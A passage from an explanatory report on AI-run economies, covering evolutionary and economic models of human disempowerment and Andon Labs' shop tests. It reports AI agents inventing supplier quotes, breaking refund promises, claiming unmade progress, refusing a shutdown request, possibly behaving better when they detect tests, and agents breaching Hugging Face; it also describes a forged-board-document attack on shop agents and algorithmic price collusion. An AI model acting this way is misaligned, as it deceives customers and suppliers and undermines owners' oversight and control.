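| Give half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Give half, and trade only with farms that give | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also require partners to enforce the same rule | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Apply the rules pragmatically | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The stricter rule protected generosity but gave people hardly any more beer, because farms rejected so many productive trades. Pragmatic farms gave people about a quarter more. Generosity declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three only about 6% of the beer reached people in the last 20 rounds.

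Competition may not explain all of that decline. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the simulation would rewrite one of its principles from scratch. If each of ten possible slots was equally likely to be chosen, a given principle had a 2.5% chance of being lost each round and an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds. The differences between constitutions are better evidence, because the rewriting was the same for all of them.

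Chassang sees an early sign of this kind of evolution in a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared techniques on a message board, and later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken belief about how the test was scored, so ideas varied and passed from one agent to another. But he found no report that agents had made complete copies of themselves, which is how farms spread in his model.

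His remedy also requires many independent producers. If one company made both the hops and the barley, nobody could refuse to trade with it. Even with many producers, an agent might publish a generous constitution but act on a different one, and a company might refuse to reveal the records that would show this.

### When people choose which systems to rescue

Chassang's farms get nothing from people, but Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that still need human help. The systems belong to lineages, groups that inherit the same behaviour, such as copies of one model. Each system either uses all its resources to multiply or spends a fraction *c* of them on serving people. In each generation, a lineage has a probability *p* of a failure that hits all its systems at once, such as a flaw in the shared model. People then help some of the systems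 recover.

Serving people pays only if they direct their help to the systems that served them. Lo and Zhao measure this with *s*, the probability that a system that serves people gets help. One that does not serve them gets it with probability 1 − *s*. The difference, *r* = 2*s* − 1, is zero if people help at random and one if they never make a mistake. If people also reward systems in normal times with an amount *B*, as a fraction of what a system normally earns, selection favours systems that always serve people when

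*rB* ≥ *c*.

The same calculation applies to the premium for caring companies. Care costs $2 and the premium is $3, so *r* must be at least two-thirds, which means customers must judge a company correctly at least five times in six.

Without such rewards, people's help after a failure still works like insurance. A lineage does best if some of its systems serve people, because those systems are more likely to survive the next failure. The best share is 20% (0.02/0.10) if failures occur in 2% of generations, serving people takes 10% of a system's resources, people make no mistakes, and systems cannot repair themselves. The share shrinks as people become less accurate, and it is zero below about 86% accuracy.

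A lineage could also spend its resources on its own means of recovery, such as backup computers. Let *ζ* be the recovery capacity that a unit of such spending buys, and *h* the capacity that people provide to each system they help. Where failures are no more likely than service is costly (*p* ≤ *c*), and people give no other rewards, serving people beats self-reliance only if

*ζ* < *rh*/*c*.

If people are right 95% of the time, *h* is 1 and service costs 10%, the limit is 0.9/0.1, or 9. With failures in 5% of generations, about 45% of a lineage's activity serves people as long as the productivity of backups is below the limit. Above it, the share drops straight to zero, so a gradual improvement in backup technology could end the service suddenly.

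Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed amount of help, each system in a larger AI population gets less of it, so serving people becomes less worthwhile. Strict control is not a simple solution either, because when people judge imperfectly, heavy penalties can make it advantageous to appear helpful or evade inspection. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favour some service to people, but too little for them to survive.

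The condition has a weakness on the human side too. Somebody has to spend time and money checking which systems deserve help, while people who never check can share the benefits. In the model, the people who check have fewer descendants, and checking disappears unless it brings them a large enough private benefit and enough people already do it. But Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait. A government could instead pay inspectors out of taxes, so that nobody could gain by leaving the checking to others.

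## From 2025: what ties companies to people once they need no workers

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems serve people partly because people might one day have to rescue them. Ordinary companies need people all the time, as workers and as customers who spend their wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if the economy no longer needed people. They think people could lose most of their influence over it even if no AI system sought power, because one employer after another found a machine that did the job better.

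### How companies stop needing people

People sometimes influence companies deliberately, by boycotting them, going on strike or refusing to work in certain industries. But most of their influence is a by-product of working and spending. Coffee is easy to buy because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and other people who earn wages want coffee. Most of what companies do depends on people as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

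AI could undo this in stages. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow, as in Critch's story. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Students and employers who expect a job to disappear stop paying for the training, which makes AI even more attractive by comparison. Eventually wages fall, and households have less to spend. Strikes lose their force because the company can run without the strikers, and an industry that people refuse to work in can use AI instead.

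Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then moved to jobs that machines could not do. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) treats AI as a continuation of this pattern and compares it to the self-acting mule, which replaced skilled workers in the cotton industry in the 1820s. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break the pattern, because the workers it replaces may not have more advanced jobs to move to. Calculators did the arithmetic while people still decided which sums were worth doing, but AI can increasingly do both.

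Wages need not fall to zero. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If $3 of computing can do an hour of an accountant's work, she can charge about $3 an hour. Some jobs may remain entirely human. But the economy grows by adding computing power, so labour's share of GDP approaches zero even if people keep working. A fall in wages may also be hard to see coming. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

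### Companies that sell to each other

If households have less to spend, companies will need other buyers, such as other companies. When a bakery buys flour, the sale still depends on people buying bread. But when it buys an oven, national accounts count the oven as investment, which is part of final output, as the bread is. An economy can therefore grow even if households buy very little, as long as companies keep buying equipment.

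Suppose a chip company, a power company and a robot company each have sales of $100 million a year. Each spends all its revenue on expansion, buying $50 million of goods from each of the other two. If the expansion lets each sell 20% more the next year, sales rise to $120 million each without any household buying anything. This is a small version of Critch's production web.

In June 2026 the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a related problem with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. People may always want some services from other people, such as coffee from a human barista, and could keep paying each other for them. But they would also spend money on automated goods, and machines would not spend any of that money on the barista's coffee. He asked whether the human part of the economy must then keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

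The three companies in the example still have owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if people receive all the income left after costs, the economy will produce chips only to the extent that they help make something people want. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that AI systems might blur the line between a company's costs and their own consumption. For example, an AI system might buy $1 billion of computing and record it as research, even though the computing served only the system's own goals. Davidson accepted that this could tilt the economy towards what AI systems prefer, and that such spending would escape taxes on AI income.

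### A smaller share of a larger economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may live well, but they have less and less influence over what the economy does. People who are absolutely disempowered struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Suppose an economy's output starts at 100 and grows 20% a year, while people's consumption starts at 60 and grows 5% a year. The human share, meaning the fraction of output that people consume, starts at 60% and is multiplied by 1.05/1.20, or 0.875, each year. After *t* years it is 0.6 × 0.875ᵗ.

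| Year | Output | People's consumption | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 619 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 159 | 4% |
| 30 | 23,738 | 259 | 1% |

After 20 years people consume 2.7 times as much as at the start, which is why some see no harm in their falling share of output. People may even have chosen it. If they own everything and reinvest 96% of output, the human share is 4%, but they could invest less and consume much more the following year. The share alone therefore doesn't show whether people have lost control, which depends on whether they could redirect the other 96%.

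Kulveit and colleagues fear that almost all economic activity could go into computing infrastructure and calculations that people neither understand nor benefit from. They would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fell, because people could no longer use the economy's resources for their own purposes.

A falling share can also lower living standards, since people and companies compete for the same land and energy. Suppose land rent is always 5% of output, and people occupy half the land. At the start they pay 2.5 in rent out of the 60 they spend. After 20 years they pay 96 out of 159. After 25 years the rent on the same land would be 238, more than their total spending of 203. People who own their land would avoid this problem, because they would pay the rent to themselves. Others might have to give up space while products that need little land, such as AI-generated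 entertainment, became almost free.

### The case for living off capital

People can do without wages if they own enough. Davidson points out that if AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, developers can keep adding more of them until competition drives those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Like Christiano, Davidson does not see why competition would force owners to give up the proceeds, even if AI runs their businesses without consulting them.

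A commenter replied that the point about wages would also apply to companies. Competition pushes their revenues towards their costs too, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to cost, but he expected them to come close.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, would instead let AI systems own property. He argues that an AI system with property would have something to lose in a revolt. Owners also share an interest in stable property rights, because each fears being next if seizing property becomes normal. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), the host summarises the future Assadi has in mind, in which AI systems enter the human property system while they still have to work with people, and later do basically all the work while people live off the land and companies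 they own.

This protects people only if AI systems that own property believe that seizing human property would put their own at risk. They might not worry about a rule that allowed seizure only from humans. Assadi's plan also weakens Davidson's argument, because AI systems that can own property and save could come to hold much of the capital.

Cheap goods strengthen the optimists' case. In the example, people could live as they did at the start on 60 of the 3,834 units produced in year 20, about 1.6% of output. Davidson thinks that someone with decent savings today could probably afford to stay alive indefinitely. But people without savings would depend on whoever controlled the resources. One reply to Davidson was that governments or rich owners might prefer to use those resources for other things, such as running AI systems that simulate the best of humanity.

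### Unequal ownership

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel also expect income to go to owners, but they think the owners will be few. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when the need for workers limited this growth. A builder gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and builders earned more. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit.

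Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mainly their homes. Robots would not make an ordinary house more productive, and a robot company looking for land could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana for the price of the median American house.

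Even people with savings may miss the best investments. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link this to companies whose main assets are ideas, which small investors cannot easily value. They expect the trend to continue, although AI might make such companies easier to value. Starting capital would also matter more, because a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back through work.

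In the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge notes that during the industrial revolution, industrialists started with much less capital than landowners but soon overtook them, because factories earned higher returns and were easier to expand than estates. Owners of today's companies could fall behind in the same way if the most valuable new assets were AI systems and computing power. A fund that held every public company would protect them only if those companies owned the new assets.

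Davidson accepts that ownership could become very concentrated, but points out that a few powerful owners would still be people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He asks why a few dozen political leaders and company heads would let themselves lose power if honest AI advisers were warning them.

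In the comments, Kulveit replied that people can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say over the money. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I went against Parliament and was beheaded. Shareholders may be easier to sideline than kings, because most of them already know little about the companies they own. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that some owners might knowingly agree to let an AI system take over after a hundred years, in return for wealth and power until then. Others would then have to accept similar terms to keep up.

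As in Critch and Christiano's debate, part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. Davidson thinks that if AI systems were that well aligned, a gradual loss of power would worry him much less than AI that seeks power.

### Depending on the state

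People who own nothing would need the government to pay them from taxes on companies. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could be easier than it is today, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to encourage work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and people see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from wages.

But owners can move their capital to avoid tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes most of a decade before she has twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, it takes less than a year. Automated factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could be built almost anywhere. Today's tax havens have small economies, so other countries can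 put pressure on them, but a haven that attracted enough automated industry could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need international agreement.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can raise at most what those resources earn, about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel consider this too little to limit inequality. The revenue could still support people if output grew fast enough. In the earlier example, 5% of output in year 20 is 192, more than the 159 that people consume.

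Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's dependence on the state would also change how the state behaves. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have had a reason to educate and listen to them. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and citizens lived on government payments, the government would have economic power over the people who are supposed to control it.

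Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on state protection. One author answered that wages give people something to fall back on. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, unlike pensioners, who may starve without their pensions.

Trammell and Patel doubt that people must be economically necessary to keep political power. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get through work and now have to get in other ways. They also suggest that people who can no longer stop production by striking might still be able to disrupt it. But that ability would be weaker against a state with a robotic army, a danger they acknowledge.

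### Spreading ownership

Davidson suggests a way for people to avoid relying on government payments indefinitely. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then receive an income directly from companies. They would still need the state to protect their property, but not to renew their payments every year.

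Trammell and Patel favour a tax on capital that rises with wealth, even though it would discourage saving and slow growth. They would tax large inheritances in particular and add to small ones. People would have spent around half of what they leave to their heirs if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less. Making it easier for small investors to pool their money, or for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, could narrow the gap in returns. Governments could also require the rich to spend a minimum amount each year, and stop poorer people from spending all the capital they live on.

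The case for these measures depends on several predictions. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complained of losing track of the parts of Trammell and Patel's argument, which include how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. If people remained essential to some important kinds of work, for example, wages could still spread the gains.

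Workers could also buy insurance while they still have wages. A fund could split each of its shares into two claims. One would become a full share if most jobs disappeared before a certain date, and the other if they did not. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who thought the risk was small would buy the second. If the risk were 1% a year, a claim to $30,000 would cost about $300. That claim would replace only one year of a $30,000 wage, so workers would need many more to cover the rest of their lives. People with no money to spare could not buy any.

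Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track the share of GDP that AI produces, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. These figures could show a loss of control that GDP alone would not show, but measuring the loss would not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

### Paying suppliers for the benefit they provide

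Redistribution gives people money to spend, but companies could still profit by selling them things that do them no good. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose changing what companies are paid for. An AI-run intermediary would represent a large group of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they helped those customers live well by the customers' own standards.

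The herbal sleeping pill in the earlier example cost 3 to make. An intermediary that measured benefits correctly would pay at most 1 for it, so the manufacturer would stop making it. The intermediary could pay between 2 and 4 for the earplugs, which would still be worth making.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* describes the design in more detail, using car repairs as an example. The intermediary asks drivers what they want and groups those with similar needs. It then invites garages to bid, with a low price for a bad result and a high one for a good result. It checks the results later and can lend garages money while they wait to be paid.

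Suppose a careful repair costs a garage $400 and has a 90% chance of lasting two years, while a careless one costs $300 and has a 30% chance. For a fixed fee of $450, the garage makes $50 on a careful repair and $150 on a careless one. If it instead receives $600 when the repair lasts and $200 when it doesn't, its average profit is $160 on a careful repair and $20 on a careless one.

Some industries already use contracts of this kind. Airlines pay for aircraft maintenance according to whether the planes can fly on schedule, and cloud computing contracts link payment to the service's reliability. The institute notes that such contracts are common only where results are easy and cheap to measure and neither side knows much more than the other. It expects AI to extend them to results that are harder to measure. In June 2025 it announced a trial with 200 people that would pay organisers of social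 events according to how much the events improved participants' lives.

The intermediary's measure of benefit would be another proxy. A garage could bribe customers to report good results, and an AI assistant could make users feel better off without helping them. Suppliers would also bear risks they can't control. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a gym can't make its members turn up or exercise properly. The intermediary could also put its own interests first, so the institute wants several audited non-profit intermediaries to compete for customers.

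The proposal also would not replace lost wages, because customers need money before an intermediary can spend it for them. It could not cover the chip, power and robot companies that sell only to each other, because they have no human customers whose benefit could be measured. Edelman and colleagues also suggest a higher tax on activity detached from human well-being, such as financial speculation in which one trader's gain is another's loss. To apply that tax to a chip factory, a government would have to trace whether its chips eventually helped produce something for people.

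## From 2025: tests in which an AI agent runs a single business

The chip, power and robot companies are imaginary, but since 2025 researchers have put AI agents in charge of real and simulated shops. Most of these tests involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders want to measure what agents can do before other people automate companies, which they expect to happen anyway. The article also says they don't want to build a chain of AI-run shops.

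### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Their first real shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month, according to Anthropic's own report on Project Vend (2025). The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees filled the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

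Claudius lost money, mostly by being too obliging. Employees talked it into discount codes, and it gave some products away. When someone questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were 99% of its customers, it said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It sold tungsten cubes, a joke item that became popular, for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only made a note of the request. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

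Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant was partly to blame, because it inclines Claude to agree to whatever a user asks. But a shopkeeper also works for an owner who isn't in the conversation. Claudius served its customers at the owner's expense, whereas the shop agent in the earlier example refused refunds to increase the owner's bank balance.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep records on customers and suppliers, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The agent still couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

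Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these returned the whole price to the customer instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so Seymour had many of Claudius's weaknesses. Dwarkesh's company of copied managers could have this problem on a much larger scale.

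A fixed procedure helped Claudius more than its boss did. Claudius had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which raised its prices and made its delivery dates more realistic.

People also had to supply legal knowledge. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The agents backed down both times when somebody corrected them. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal orders, but these agents did not recognise that a law applied, and a company with no staff would have nobody to tell them.

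### Forged orders

Anthropic's employees eventually tired of tricking the agents, so the company let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try. Starting with $1,000, the agents there bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. A passage from the newspaper's article, quoted on Hacker News, describes an official-looking fake document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Seymour discussed the document with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. The business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

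A later agent was harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. When one of them sent it a fake letter on hotel paper that named senior colleagues, Vendo refused to treat it as official. Vendo also turned down requests for firearms and marijuana.

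Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent running a shop should refuse that request from a customer but obey it from the owner. It would be hard to govern if it rejected everyone's orders, and easy to rob if it accepted forgeries. Owners therefore need a way to prove who they are, such as the digital certificates in the A-corp proposal, and the agent has to obey an owner who provides that proof, even when the order is to shut down.

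### A simulated year

Testing one agent in a real shop takes months, and no two agents face the same customers. Andon Labs therefore also uses Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of business and scores an agent by its final bank balance. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee, and some deliveries arrive late or not at all. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs averages the final balance over five runs.

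Models from late 2024 could not handle the first version of the test. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of the company's work, reports that even the best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime in progress and declared its business metaphysically impossible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 exceeded the human baseline.

Scores on the second version then rose quickly. Radio Royal reports that Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of about $8,017 in February 2026. Claude Opus 5 led the ranking at the end of July with about $11,182, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI cites this estimate to show how much models could still improve.

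| Model | Average final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

### Refunds and invented quotes

Andon Labs instructed Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year of operation". When a simulated customer asked for a refund on an out-of-date Snickers bar, the model agreed, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and never paid. The refund would have cost a tiny fraction of the $8,000 the model finished with, but its instruction gave it no reason to pay.

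It also lied to suppliers. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 claimed in one negotiation that other distributors were offering it crisps for $0.50 to $0.80 a packet. Andon Labs found that the model had invented these offers. Friedman excluded deception and fraud from his defence of profit, so it wouldn't cover the lie to the supplier or the broken promise to the customer.

Results from Anthropic's models suggest some connection between higher scores and dishonesty, though the two did not always go together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking conduct in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, but none in Opus 4.8, the model it tested in May 2026. According to the French account, Anthropic had used Andon Labs' earlier findings to adjust the training of Opus 4.8. The new model also earned less, possibly because an honest seller, who pays refunds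 and doesn't bluff suppliers, keeps less cash. But it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate Andon Labs test, so part of the drop in earnings may have had nothing to do with honesty.

The improvement in conduct did not last. In the run where Opus 5 ignored refund complaints, it was competing against other AI sellers, and TechRepublic reported that it also invented supplier bids. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings could both be correct if the model is honest in most settings but less honest when it has to make as much money as possible, which is the setting a company's owners would mostly care about.

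In about a year, the typical failure had reversed. Claudius gave away its owner's money because customers asked for it, while Opus 4.6 kept a customer's money because a refund would have lowered its score. More capable models are only part of the explanation, because the tests also differed. Claudius was told to generate profits, and its customers were real people who spent months looking for ways to get free goods. Opus 4.6's instructions included the words "whatever it takes", and its customers were simulated. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these things at a time, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the models and how much from the instructions.

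### Whether a simulation counts

Models may cheat in these tests because they know nobody will be hurt. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 apparently recognised that it was in a simulation. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* states that the models in Opus 5's competitive test also knew they were in one. Refusing a refund to a customer who doesn't exist could be as harmless as bluffing at poker, which a person who is honest at work may also do.

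One of Andon Labs's founders replied that people playing a video game know when the game is over, but that it is less clear whether models can tell a simulation from reality reliably enough to hold back when their actions are real.

An episode in Project Vend gives this reply some support. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claudius ran on a model from early 2025, and later models may be better at telling what is real. But an agent could make a costly mistake even if it were less confused than this.

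Suppose agents run 1,000 real shops and cheat only when they believe their customers are simulated. If the agents in 1% of the shops wrongly believe this, they will cheat real people. Those ten shops might be hard to find, because the agents in the other 990 would behave well.

The objection also casts doubt on good results. If models behave differently when they think they are being tested, Opus 4.8 might have been honest because it recognised the test, just as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected one. Better evidence would come from running the same model, with the same instruction, in a real business whose records outsiders could check. The real shops that Andon Labs has opened since then don't quite provide this, because they have used different models and instructions.

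### A shop with rent and staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an AI agent named Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and the task of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, found painters and hired the staff. Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI system, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

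The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes the first weeks. Luna kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Staff scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. There were no price tags, so customers picked up a telephone receiver and asked Luna what things cost. By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. The rent alone is about $250 a day.

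By mid-September Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The business may have lost more than $40,000. Five months' rent alone is $37,500, so either sales covered almost all the other costs, including wages and stock, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills separately. The second explanation is more plausible given that the reporter found the shop empty.

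Luna treated its staff as leniently as Claudius had treated its customers. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

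This suggests that the shop's main problems so far are poor memory and poor judgement about what people want to buy, but it does not show that agents in real shops are honest when honesty would lose them money. Under competition, a gift shop with these problems would quickly run out of money if it had to cover its costs from sales, whereas one that lied successfully could stay in business until somebody caught it.

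### A café and two software businesses

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where the agent Mona supervises human baristas. In both the café and the company's shop, a lead agent acts as chief executive and other agents handle purchasing, messages and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. The French account reports that the café, like the shop, lost money at first because of its rent and wages. It says both improved as newer models arrived, but gives no figures for the improvement.

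Agents have needed human help even at software companies, which should be easier to automate because they have no shelves to fill or coffee to make. At HurumoAI, the startup where the journalist Evan Ratliff shared the chief executive role with an agent, the agents needed him to set them to work and sometimes reported progress they had not made. The agents behind the Listen app needed people to open its accounts and approve its spending. Those tasks depend as much on other organisations' rules as on the agents' abilities, because a bank or an app store needs to know whom it is dealing with.

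### What people still do

None of these businesses is fully automated. In the physical ones, people stock shelves, open the doors and watch for thieves. They also sign leases, obtain permits and serve as the legal employer. Andon Labs employs Andon Market's staff itself and guarantees their pay so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

Management is closer to full automation, but accounts differ on how close. Petersson told *Fortune* that his agents run businesses with no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that in one week Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule without asking anyone, but referred broken tools and uncertain strategic questions to a human "Board". People also step in when Luna has not asked, as the dismissal in August shows. When Luna cancels a shift,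 people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay.

A clerk at the shop told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to remove it. It also asked a worker to check things in the back, but he sometimes ignored it because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. A company without employees would have nobody to overrule such requests.

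Petersson thinks full replacement is zero years away for a vending machine business, about two years away for a company like Walmart and five for health care. His "zero" can refer only to decisions, since people still fill the machines. He also doubts that people could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office, although his own company estimates that a strong human strategy in the simulated business would achieve more than five times Opus 5's result. An agent running Walmart would have far more to keep track of than Vendo, the agent at the *Fortune* conference, which lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. Vendo recorded purchases it had not made, then bought everything the night before the event.

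Andon Labs nevertheless began offering its system, Pion, to other companies in September 2026. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, and it gives agents access to a business's email, telephone, bank account and web browser. Andon Labs acknowledges the danger of autonomous companies that nobody controls, and says that automated monitoring is its top priority. If that monitoring replaces human review, it will have to detect failures like Luna's forgotten attendance policy and have the authority to stop an agent that is making money by cheating.

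## How AI sellers compete: experiments from 2020 to 2026

Automated monitoring inside a single company might catch an agent that invents a supplier's quote, but it could easily miss one that answers a rival's email and raises its prices the next day. Economists call this collusion, meaning that sellers coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level. Buyers then lose the protection of being able to shop elsewhere. Since 2020 researchers have tested whether software that sets prices will collude, first with simple learning programs and later with language models.

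### Programs that learned to keep prices high

People who fix prices usually have to talk to each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could do it without communicating. They simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Such a program keeps a table of estimates, one for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. After every round the program revises the entry it has just used:

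*Q* ← (1 − *α*)*Q* + *α*(*π* + *δQ*′).

*Q* is the estimated long-run profit from that price, *π* is the profit the program has just made, and *Q*′ is the highest estimate for the situation it now faces. *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor *δ*, 0.95 in the main simulations, is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this round's. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random one, less often over time.

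Each unit cost 1 to make. Because the two products differed slightly, competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). The programs typically reached between 70% and 90%, though nobody had told them to cooperate.

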